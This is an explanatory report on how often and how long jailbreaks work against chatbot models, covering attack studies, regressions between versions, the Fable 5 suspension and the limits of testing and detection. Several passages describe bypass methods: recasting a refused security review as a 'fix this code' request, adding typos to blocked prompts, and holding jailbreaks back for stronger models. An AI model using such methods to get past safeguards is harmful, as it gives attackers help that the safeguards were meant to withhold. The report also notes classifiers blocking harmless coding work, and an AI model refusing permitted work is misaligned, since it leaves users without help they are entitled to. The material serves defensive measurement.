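Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) compared Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 by attacking them with 7,826 harmful intents, or things an attacker might want, in ten categories (*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026).

All three models faced two kinds of attack on every intent, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model. Tree search is an adaptive attack in which an attacking model writes several versions of a request, scores the replies and develops the most promising versions further. In one-shot persuasion, the attacking model rewrites the request once, for example with a claim of authority or a hypothetical scenario, and gets no feedback. A person could easily type this second kind of message.

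An automated scorer picked out apparent successes, and five models, each from a different company, then judged each one. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five judged the answer harmful. The scorer didn't pass on successful attempts it missed, so the true rates may be higher.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
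| Success, tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success, one-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success among replies, tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Success among replies, persuasion | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 was the most resistant of the three models, and its successor, Fable 5.1, was the least. Persuasion showed the largest change, from 33 jailbreaks on Fable 5 to 597 on Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 did worst instead if only one or two judges had to agree, but Fable 5 did best under every judging rule.

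Fixed templates, such as encodings and stock role-play prompts, succeeded in only 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of the same number against Fable 5. Franco didn't run them on Fable 5.1, so a regression there is possible. Franco tested a fourth attack, which repeatedly rewrites a single prompt, on only some of the intents for the two older models and didn't run it on Fable 5.1.

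The models also had different weak points. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation and 31.7% of those involving white-collar crime. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 21.9% of attempts to get help developing software exploits, while neither Fable model gave any.

These differences matter for routing, the choice of which model handles a request. Fable 5's app sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so a question that looks like hacking may go to the model that did worse on hacking questions. Franco tested the models through a programming interface, not the app, where other safeguards may catch the answer. Still, a company can expose users to different weaknesses by changing its routing, without updating any model.

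On child safety, Fable 5.1's result under tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, but the number of jailbreaks under persuasion rose from 1 to 34. The total across both attacks hardly changed, going from 77 to 75. Franco takes the drop under tree search as evidence that targeted fixes work, but the improvement may be specific to that attack.

#### The effect of missing replies

Fable 5 often returned an empty reply, which can't count as harmful. Under tree search, it answered only about half of the attempts, so the attack success rate was 5.02% across all attempts but 9.74% among those it answered. By the second measure, it was barely better than Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that most of its advantage under tree search came from empty replies.

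A written refusal still counts as a reply, so an outer safeguard may have blocked some of the attempts that got no reply, although the study wasn't designed to test those safeguards. If so, an update that blocked fewer requests would raise the success rate even if the model's own refusals stayed the same. This could explain much of the rise under tree search between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but it can't explain the rise under persuasion, where the success rate went from 0.69% to 9.50% even among attempts that got a reply.

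The rates among replies are also hard to compare, because each model answered a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 didn't reply to the most blatant prompts, the ones it did answer may have been harder to recognize as harmful. The rate across all attempts is a better measure of how often an attack gets harmful help.

#### A different attacker

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and replaced the attacking model, Qwen3-32B, with the newer Qwen3.8-27B because Qwen3-32B was no longer the strongest available. A better attacker would have raised the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 even if the model were exactly as resistant as Fable 5.

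Franco argues that the new attacker can't account for the whole difference, because it should have done better in every test. Instead, the gap was much larger under persuasion than under tree search, and the child-safety result under tree search improved. The argument has some force, but tree search can recover from a poor first message by trying again, whereas one-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single message. A better writer might therefore make the most difference with persuasion.

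Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the change came from the model, but Franco hasn't done this. It is fairly likely that Fable 5.1 is easier to persuade than Fable 5, but much less certain that persuasion became 18 times as successful. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker, so their results can be compared directly, and they show an overall improvement.

### Evidence that newer models are safer

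Over longer periods, resistance to known attacks does seem to have improved. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, using 60 harmful questions and counting an attack as successful only if the answer fully met the request. Success rates generally fell as models got newer, most clearly within a single family. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, reports a similar jump in resistance among reasoning models. The most resistant models it tested, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an average attack success rate of about 17%, though the strongest attacks still worked more than half the time.

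Both studies used published attacks, which developers of newer models have had time to train against. The falling success rates are therefore weaker evidence that newer models resist new wordings, or that a particular update kept all of the previous version's refusals.

Comparing different releases of a benchmark is even less informative. In the MLCommons benchmark, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and by only 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the smaller increase as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judges had all changed.

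Al Hasan and Biswas found that models from the same family tend to behave alike. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, harmful answers stayed below 0.12% on one benchmark, while needless refusals rose only from 6.62% to 8.61%. Across Qwen models, needless refusals stayed low and harmful answers fell slightly. The researchers suggest that tests of one version are reasonably representative of its family, at least for the generations they studied. But they compared few generations, the difference between families wasn't statistically significant, and their prompts weren't jailbreaks, so the results are weak evidence about resistance to attack.

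### How common regressions are

Updates usually seem to weaken a model's refusals in some areas. The studies by Franco, by Ford and colleagues and by FAR.AI include seven comparisons between an older and a newer model in which attacks succeeded on both. In six of them, the newer model did worse on at least one kind of attack or request; Pixtral was the exception. Fable 5, for example, was much more resistant than Claude Opus 4.8 overall but did worse on misinformation. FAR.AI also compared Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no universal jailbreaks in any of the four.

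Some of these losses may be due to chance, since when results are divided into dozens of categories, at least one will nearly always get worse. Qwen's two-point rise on text prompts could easily be noise. The rise from 33 persuasive jailbreaks to 597 is too large to be noise, although the new attacker may account for some of it.

The newer model did worse on the study's broadest measure in four of the seven comparisons, but this is a small sample, and researchers may be more likely to publish a surprising decline than an expected improvement. These results and the long-term improvement in *JailMeter* suggest that models become more resistant over several generations, although individual updates often make them less so. A company that tested Fable 5 and relied on those results after moving to Fable 5.1 would probably have overestimated how well its chatbot could resist a persuasive user.

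## How long a weakness stays open

A company that moves its chatbot to a newer model may introduce a weakness that the old one lacked. The harm depends partly on the exposure window, which runs from the day the weakness becomes exploitable in a deployed system until someone fixes it or withdraws the system. The window can be open for months before anyone knows about the weakness.

Suppose that after an update on April 1, the publisher's chatbot will again name the murderer in Welsh. On April 20, a reader finds a message that gets the name and posts it on a fan forum, where other readers copy it. Someone tells the publisher on May 15. The publisher restores the Welsh examples on June 10, then tests the fix with the reader's message and several rewordings. The weakness was open for 70 days, but a publisher that counted from the report would record 26. If the fix had covered only the reader's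 exact words and the publisher had skipped the test, the weakness would have stayed open after June 10.

The dates of the report and the fix are usually the easiest to establish. The date of the change that opened the weakness is harder, because the developer has to test old versions to find it. The date of first discovery may never be known, since the first person to find a weakness may keep quiet. Most estimates of how long a weakness was open are therefore minimums.

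### Why weaknesses turn up at releases

People now claim to have jailbroken new models within days of release. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* says these claims and the disputes that follow are as predictable as the launches. A release gives everyone access at the same time, the first person to break a new model gets a lot of attention, and testers can easily rerun their old prompts on it.

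Attackers seem to have responded to releases in 2023 too. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online over the previous year. The prompts were longest in June, September and November, when OpenAI released versions of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards. People may have been adding text to get past the new safeguards, although the researchers didn't test this.

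A burst of testing can make an old weakness look new. Suppose testers would find a certain weakness in one session out of a thousand, and they run ten sessions a week. After a year, or 520 sessions, the chance that someone has found it is about 41%. Then the developer releases a new version with the same weakness, and testers run 5,000 sessions in the first week. The chance of finding it that week is over 99%. People would probably blame the new version for a weakness that had been open for a year.

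*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that a jailbreak that works reliably on one model is more likely to work on another if both started from the same pretrained model. Of the 3,212 prompts in the study, 151 worked at least nine times in ten on every model tested. Developers often build several versions on one pretrained model, so a new version may inherit weaknesses from the last.

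A developer can check whether a weakness is new by running the same attack on the previous version. An old technique can also first work on a new model, in which case the exposure window starts when that model is released, even if the prompt has been online for years. Huang and colleagues found, for example, that larger models are better at carrying out complicated jailbreak prompts, which can make them easier to attack.

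### The suspension of Fable 5

The best-documented recent case began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers gave both models, and an Opus model, open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request, describes the test in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code instead. They then used a manual, multi-step process to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

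The two requests call for much of the same work, but only one mentions security. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that the model had to find the flaws to fix them, so an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws to exploit.

Amazon raised its concerns with senior US officials on Thursday, June 11, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. It's unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or at the government's request. Administration officials said they then spent nearly 24 hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but a source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company had 90 minutes to do so and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

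At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using either model. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The suspension ended Fable 5's exposure after about three days, before anyone had fixed the weakness. According to Semafor, the government suspected that a group linked to China might already have used the same technique, but the evidence was unclear. Anthropic disputed the suggestion and said officials had never raised it with the company.

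Anthropic then tried Amazon's examples on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the one exploit demonstration. Models therefore had this ability before Fable 5 was released. Fable 5 added stronger safeguards meant to withhold such help, but the request had got past them.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations on June 26 and lifted the export controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during coding and debugging, though the company didn't say how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's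 Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained at launch that Fable 5 was too restrictive.

Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws, so a user may get help finding them anyway unless Opus's own safeguards prevent it. This routing makes sense if the aim is to withhold only what Fable 5 can do and weaker models can't, but then it's hard to see why the original finding justified a suspension.

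#### Criticism of the government's response

Moussouris wrote during the suspension that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defending software. People who maintain code need a model that can fix bugs and test the patches, and an attacker can ask it to do the same things.

The added false alarms are the drawback she predicted, although the 99% block rate may seem to prove her wrong. A list that Anthropic published after the model's return also gives her view some support. It includes fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities among the benign uses that Fable 5's classifiers are not intended to block. The new classifier seems to stop Amazon's technique partly by blocking work that Anthropic would like to allow.

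Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signers argued that other models were already finding bugs and writing working exploits, and that the controls would take good tools away from defenders while Chinese models kept improving. Critics also feared that AI companies would respond by removing abilities that defenders already rely on.

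Moussouris had read the Amazon paper, but she said the others who signed the letter had not. The letter is therefore better evidence of what security professionals need, and of what other models can do, than of what Amazon found. Her own account is more useful for learning what Amazon found, although Anthropic chose her as a reviewer. The strongest evidence against the suspension is that much weaker models could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anyone with Amazon's examples could check this.

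Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is the company's summary of their view, but the Commerce Department had imposed the controls.

#### What the fix covers

The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. It doesn't measure how often the classifier would block a new wording of the same request, which an attacker would try next. To find out whether the weakness is closed, a developer has to test those rewordings too.

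Anthropic has said it will keep refining the classifier to reduce false alarms. Loosening a safeguard can open a weakness, so it needs its own check. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that when the company later retrained the model's biology classifier to allow more harmless work, it verified that the new version still generally blocked harmful requests.

### How long jailbreak prompts keep working

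Researchers often assume that a published jailbreak won't work for long. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025), a study of jailbreaks disguised as stories, says that developers' continuous updates may make its attacks less effective, but does not measure how quickly. FAR.AI's researchers rewrote known attacks because the published versions might no longer work.

Some failures end quickly. The outdated instructions that contributed to Grok's antisemitic posts were live for 16 hours, and OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic version of GPT-4o three days after finishing the rollout. But many users noticed these public failures without looking for them, and the Fable 5 case had the attention of the White House. A weakness could last much longer if only a few people know about it and have reasons to keep it secret. Well-known cases will therefore make weaknesses seem to close faster than they usually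 do.

Shen and colleagues tested the same jailbreak prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. They grouped the prompts they had collected by wording, then tested 55 from the 11 largest groups and 129 from the smaller ones. The test questions covered 13 subjects that OpenAI's policies restricted, from malware to legal advice. The model answered about 41% of these questions without any jailbreak, because it was fairly willing to discuss the milder subjects.

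| GPT-3.5 version, 2023 | No jailbreak | Prompts from large groups: average / best | Prompts from small groups: average / best |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 41.0% | 68.5% / 99.8% | 64.4% / 100% |
| June 13 | 41.3% | 67.1% / 99.7% | 61.4% / 100% |
| November 6 | 41.6% | 10.3% / 47.7% | 16.2% / 86.7% |

The prompts worked about as well in June as in March, but much less well in November. Someone who always used the latest version would have had a working jailbreak for at least 104 days, the time between the March and June versions. The fix could have come at any point in the next 146 days, so the weakness may have stayed open for as long as 250 days, plus any time before March.

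OpenAI seems to have fixed the weakness by making the system recognize the jailbreak prompts, since the system still answered questions asked without them as often as before. The November version refused even to add one and one when the question came inside a jailbreak prompt that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues inferred from this that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

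They then tried to get past the safeguard by rewording the prompts. Adding typos to 5% of the words raised the average success rate from 10.3% to 38.8%. For the most effective prompt, the rate rose from 47.7% to 77.8%, or to 85.7% with typos in 10% of the words. It usually took fewer than ten rewordings to do better than the original prompt. The update had stopped many exact prompts from working, but the same techniques still worked if an attacker changed a few words.

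#### Time online and time working

The study also found five prompts that worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earliest had been online for over 240 days, but it may not have worked for all of that time, since a prompt can stay on a website long after a developer has blocked it.

A short time online is also weak evidence that a prompt stopped working. Prompts in the small groups circulated for an average of 42 days, compared with 208 days for the large groups. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread more widely and inspire more variants, but the prompts from small groups were nearly as effective as the others on the March version, averaging a 64.4% success rate compared with 68.5%. Three of them still worked more than 80% of the time on the November version. Many of the prompts from small groups probably disappeared because few people had noticed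 them.

One group of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord, a chat platform with private servers, to the public forum Reddit. The people using these prompts had asked each other not to post them publicly, to avoid detection. A developer that watched only public forums would have missed them during that time.

Reporting a weakness doesn't guarantee a quick response either. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and four other organizations. By the time they submitted their paper, only the research group LMSYS had acknowledged the report. OpenAI's November update may have been unrelated to it.

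These measurements are three years old, and developers have since become much better at stopping known prompts, so the results don't show how long a jailbreak typically lasts on a current model. They are still evidence against the claim that simple attacks always stop working within days. The Fable 5 case is poor support for that claim, because few weaknesses lead a government to shut down the product.

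### Older models that stay in service

A fix in a new model doesn't protect people who still use the old one. Businesses often build their products on a specific version of a model so that its behavior won't change. The developer can still update the safeguards around the old model, but a weakness in the weights will usually last until the developer retires that version.

A model can stay in service for more than a year. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet exactly one year after the date in the version's name, and Claude 3.5 Haiku after about 16 months. Claude 3 Haiku, dated March 7, 2024, stayed in service until April 20, 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic gave developers 60 days' notice that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5, released on November 24, 2025, so that model will have been available for almost 14 months.

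Companies were still paying for many of these models in July 2026, according to estimates from Ramp that Willison (2026) reproduces. Ramp is a payment card company that uses billing data from 70,000 businesses to track which AI models they buy.

| Claude model | Share of spending on Anthropic's models, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6.9% |
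| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.7% |

Opus 4.8's share of business spending was three and a half times Fable 5's. In Nicola Franco's tests, Opus 4.8 sometimes gave harmful help with developing software exploits, while Fable 5 never did. The model that businesses spent most on therefore still had a weakness that Fable 5 apparently lacked, although outer safeguards may block some of the harmful answers.

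Haiku 4.5's 1.0% share of spending probably understates its use, because the model is small and cheap, so the same money buys more requests. Haiku 4.5 became far more willing to give a steroid recipe when the person asking was the listener's sister. Nobody has published the same test on the newest Claude models, so they may share the weakness.

Retiring old models sooner would shorten the time some weaknesses stay open, but it would also force companies to move to new versions before testing them, and a new version can have weaknesses of its own. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists other drawbacks of retirement, such as the loss to users who value a particular model and to researchers who want to study it. Developers can't fully retire open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it, weaknesses included, indefinitely.

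### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

An attacker who finds a jailbreak may want to wait before using it. A later model could be more useful for crime, and using the jailbreak now might lead the developer to discover and block it. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* presents a simple mathematical model of this choice.

The attacker waits d months. The jailbreak has a half-life of h months, meaning that its chance of still working halves every h months. The abilities of AI models double every t months, and the model assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to what the attacker can gain. If using the jailbreak today would bring in $100, then using it after one doubling would bring in $200, and after two doublings $300. The expected value of waiting, compared with a value of 1 for using the jailbreak today, is

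V(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t)

The first part is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is what it would be worth if it did. To find the best delay, we can take the logarithm of V and set its derivative to zero:

1/(t + d) − (ln 2)/h = 0

The best delay is therefore d = h/ln 2 − t. If this comes out negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once.

The essay takes t to be 4.3 months, based on estimates by the evaluation group METR of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is growing. With a half-life of six months, the best delay is 6/0.693 − 4.3, or about 4.4 months. By then the jailbreak has about a 60% chance of still working, and would be worth about twice as much if it does. Waiting therefore gains the attacker 22% on average, with about a 40% chance of ending up with nothing.

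The best delay depends heavily on the half-life. If the half-life is below about three months, waiting never increases the expected value. If it is a year, the best delay is about 13 months, which nearly doubles the expected value. The essay notes that flaws in ordinary software survive a median of about five years before someone discovers and discloses them. If jailbreaks had a half-life that long, the formula's best delay would be almost seven years, which is hard to take seriously as a prediction about AI models. Nobody knows the half-life of a current jailbreak, so the 4.4 months is only an illustration.

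The model also assumes that attackers plan ahead and that developers strengthen their safeguards when they learn of new attacks. The essay describes it as reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence. It also acknowledges that some new models are still vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. An attacker who expects a developer to leave a weakness open can use it now and reuse it later, but the formula counts only one use. An attacker who needs money this month also has a reason not to wait.

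Simple prompt attacks are probably not worth saving for later. Many people might think of asking a model to fix some code, so an attacker who held back that request would risk someone else reporting it first. An elaborate method that divides a harmful task among several AI agents is less likely to occur to others, and may keep working for longer. The Discord users who kept their prompts off public forums took a middle course, using the prompts while trying to make them last.

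If some attackers are saving attacks for later, tests based on known attacks will make current safeguards look stronger than they are. The saved attacks would also tend to appear around releases. The formula treats progress as smooth, but attackers get access to new abilities when a developer releases a model, so they have little reason to use a saved attack a week before a major launch.

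## Why these attacks are hard to detect

A weakness can stay open for months because nobody notices it. When the publisher's chatbot names the murderer in Welsh, nothing crashes, and the conversation looks like any other polite exchange in the log. To find the weakness, someone has to read that conversation and recognize that the chatbot should have refused, or test a similar message and get the same result.

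### Prompts that look like ordinary work

The attacks that still work on the newest models often look like ordinary requests. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, persuasion and adaptive rewriting accounted for 94% of the confirmed jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 and 97% of those on Fable 5. Encodings and stock templates accounted for the rest. The published examples from Opus 4.8 present harmful requests as security training, authorized testing of a company's defenses or advice for parents. A filter can look for Base64 or a famous role-play script, but it can't block every mention of security training without blocking the people who provide it. Fable 5 found software flaws when asked to fix code, a request that is even harder to spot as an attack because it is one of the most common that programmers make.

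Sometimes the wording of a single request doesn't show whether it is harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a policy that lets people use the model to look for vulnerabilities in code, but prohibits long automated searches for vulnerabilities and chains of exploits against other people's live systems. A message from a permitted project could be identical to one from a prohibited project. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitors caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. The examples differ, so the comparison is rough, but attack and defense probably overlap more in cybersecurity.

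### Different answers to the same prompt

A tester who sends the right prompt may still miss the weakness, because models choose their words partly at random. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured this on 20 open models from 2024 or earlier. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (harmless or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harm).

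For most prompts, all ten scores were the same. For about a quarter, the scores differed by at least 0.75, and for nearly one in five they spanned the whole range, so the same prompt got a harmless answer on one run and full help on another.

Angell and colleagues therefore use two measures. A jailbreak's strength is the average of the ten scores, and its success is the highest. If nine answers score 0 and one scores 1, the strength is 0.1 and the success is 1. A tester who ran that prompt once would have about a 90% chance of concluding that the model was safe, while an attacker could keep asking until a harmful answer appeared.

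Setting randomness to zero doesn't fully solve the problem, since GPT-4 still gave varying answers at that setting in earlier work. Testing at zero would also be an odd choice for a chatbot whose users get randomly varied answers.

#### Counting the tries until a model gives in

*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) measures how many tries it takes to get the first harmful answer, much as medical researchers measure the time until a patient relapses. Each try counts as one unit of time.

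Some prompts get no harmful answer before the test ends. Statisticians call these cases censored. A prompt that has failed ten times might work on the eleventh try or never, so the correct entry for it is "more than ten tries". The survival function S(t) is the probability that the model has given no harmful answer after t tries. The hazard h(t) is the probability that try t works if all the earlier ones failed:

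h(t) = (S(t−1) − S(t)) / S(t−1)

Topol estimated S(t) with the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies together the shares of remaining prompts that fail at each try. If 6 of 60 prompts work on the first try and 3 of the remaining 54 work on the second, S(2) is 54/60 × 51/54, or 0.85.

Topol sent 60 harmful prompts word for word to three small open models, starting a new conversation each time and stopping after a harmful answer or ten tries.

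| Model | Prompts that worked within five tries | Within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 26 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 of 60 | 4 of 60 |

A test that stopped after five tries would have missed two of the four prompts that worked on Qwen.

On Phi-3 Mini, the hazard fell from an average of about 11% per try over the first five tries to about 3% over the next five. This is probably because the easy prompts worked early and dropped out of the count, leaving prompts that rarely or never work. Topol instead suggests that the model's safeguards weaken during an early window, and that closer monitoring or clearing the conversation during this window might help. But every try began a new conversation, so the model had no memory of the earlier ones and couldn't have weakened or recovered.

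### What a clean test can rule out

If a tester sends n independent attacks, each with success rate p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest success rate at which all n attacks would still fail at least 5% of the time. For large n, that rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So even if 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%.

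Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random attacks on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. By the same rule, those attacks could have come from a pool in which about 0.3% are universal jailbreaks, which would be 300,000 in a pool of 100 million. The real number may well be zero, but a sample of 1,000 is too small to show that.

The tests also have to be independent. Sending three prompts a hundred times each gives a good estimate of how the model responds to those three, but little information about how it would respond to the next wording an attacker might try.

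Detecting a small change takes much more data. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write new final answers for real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, and estimated that the share of answers with prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. A tester would need roughly 235,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

#### Testing at the right time

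Even a perfect test can detect a weakness only if it runs while the weakness is open. If a weakness opens on a random day and lasts w days, and a test runs every T days, the chance that a test runs in that time is w/T, or 100% if w is longer than T. For a weakness that lasts five days, that chance is 5.6% with a test every 90 days and 71% with a weekly test.

| Time the weakness was open | Test every 90 days | Weekly test | Daily test |
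|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (Grok's outdated instructions) | 0.7% | 9.5% | 67% |
| 3 days (Fable 5 before its suspension) | 3.3% | 43% | 100% |
| 5 days | 5.6% | 71% | 100% |
| 104 days (the shortest estimate for GPT-3.5's 2023 jailbreaks) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that the test always detects an open weakness. If a prompt works on one try in ten and the tester sends it once a week, the chance of catching a five-day weakness falls from 71% to about 7%. Sending the prompt twenty times in each weekly test would raise that chance to about 63%. Customers therefore need to know both the schedule and the number of tries to judge how likely a company is to notice a problem.

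### Alerts that are nearly all false

A developer can also look for attacks in real traffic, but they are rare there. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, ten million requests would include 100 attacks. A detector that catches 99.7% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests would catch nearly all of them, but it would also flag about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about one alert in 100 would be correct.

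Catching the last 0.3% of attacks would hardly change this. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would help much more, because about one alert in 11 would then be correct.

Some kinds of harmful output are more common than one in 100,000. OpenAI estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. A detector with the same error rates would be correct in about one of every 13 alerts for these turns. For prohibited sexual content, estimated at 70 in 100,000, about two in five alerts would be correct. These estimates cover all policy violations, not only jailbreaks, so deliberate attacks may be rarer. False alarms make up the largest share of alerts for the rarest kinds of misuse, which may also be the most dangerous.

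OpenAI reduces the problem by checking conversations in two steps. A fast classifier picks out those related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether the content is dangerous. If the first step passed on 1% of requests and missed no attacks, one in 1,000 of the remaining requests would be an attack. If the second step had the same error rates as in the first example, about half of the requests it flagged would be attacks. Its error rates would probably be higher, because a harmless question about malware looks much more like an attack than a request for a soup recipe does. Detectors also tend to miss more attacks as attackers change their methods.

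### Judges that disagree about harm

Automated judges usually decide whether a test attack has succeeded, and their errors can be larger than the measured differences between models. In Franco's comparison of Claude models, a panel of five judge models confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the successes that the automated scorer flagged, depending on the model and the attack.

The share of flagged successes that the panel confirmed was lowest, at 15.5%, for an attack on Opus 4.8 that repeatedly rewrites a single prompt. The panel confirmed 333 successes in 4,346 attempts (7.7%), which implies that the scorer flagged about 2,150 attempts, or 49%. The share was highest for tree search on Fable 5.1, where the scorer's success rate was about 9.3% and the panel's was 8.8%. A tester who trusted the scorers would have thought the first attack about five times as successful as the second, although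 the panel's rates were nearly the same. The two tests used different scorers, which may explain some of the gap.

The rewriting attack may also have exploited the scorer's mistakes. It could make up to 12 rewrites in each of eight parallel runs, and it stopped early when the scorer judged an answer harmful. Each extra answer was another chance for the scorer to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one, which could end the search.

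Repeating a prompt to allow for random variation also raises the chance of a false success. FAR.AI's judges wrongly marked 2.3% of harmless answers as successful attacks. At that rate, ten harmless answers have about a 21% chance of producing at least one false success, if the errors are independent. A tester who sends each prompt ten times and keeps the highest score will therefore miss fewer real weaknesses, but will also report more false ones unless someone checks the apparent successes.

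Adding more judges helps, but the measured success rate then depends on how many must agree. Of all the answers the panel examined, Gemini 3.8 Flash judged 20.0% harmful and GPT-6 Astra Pro 66.5%. For the two attacks tested on all three Claude models, the success rate on Opus 4.8 was 10.39% when one judge's vote was enough and 1.37% when all five had to agree.

People can miss harmful answers too, especially if they read only the beginning. Franco read a random sample of persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 that all five judges had called harmful. In roughly a fifth of them, the answer began with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark and then supplied what the user wanted. One reply declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things to recognize. A program that looks for refusal phrases would count this answer as safe, and so might an employee skimming a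 log. No one has checked a large sample of the judges' decisions by hand.

FAR.AI's researchers told their human labelers to judge the whole answer rather than its opening. Two people labeling the same answers agreed well but not perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The automated judges missed about a third of the successful biology jailbreaks, compared with 11.4% of the cybersecurity ones, so some of the apparent difference in a model's resistance between the two subjects could come from the judges' errors.

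### Test prompts that models have already seen

Models learn from public web pages, so a published test prompt can end up in the training data of the next model. If the prompt appears there with a refusal, the model may learn to refuse that wording but still answer the same request worded differently. The old test will then make the model look safer than it is.

A published prompt can also make a model look worse. Web pages about a safety test often include examples of a model misbehaving, and a model trained on those pages might continue the scenario the same way. Some Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models broke the rules far more often in a well-known published scenario about insider trading than in much shorter versions of it. Training data may not fully explain this, because the models also broke the rules more often in new versions about as long as the original than in the shorter ones.

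To measure the distortion, a tester can write new prompts that match the published ones in meaning and length. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2 of 100 published prompts and 15 of 100 new ones. The 15% is a better estimate of how often the model will give harmful answers to an attacker's own wording. The tester has to keep the new prompts private, or the next model may learn from them too.

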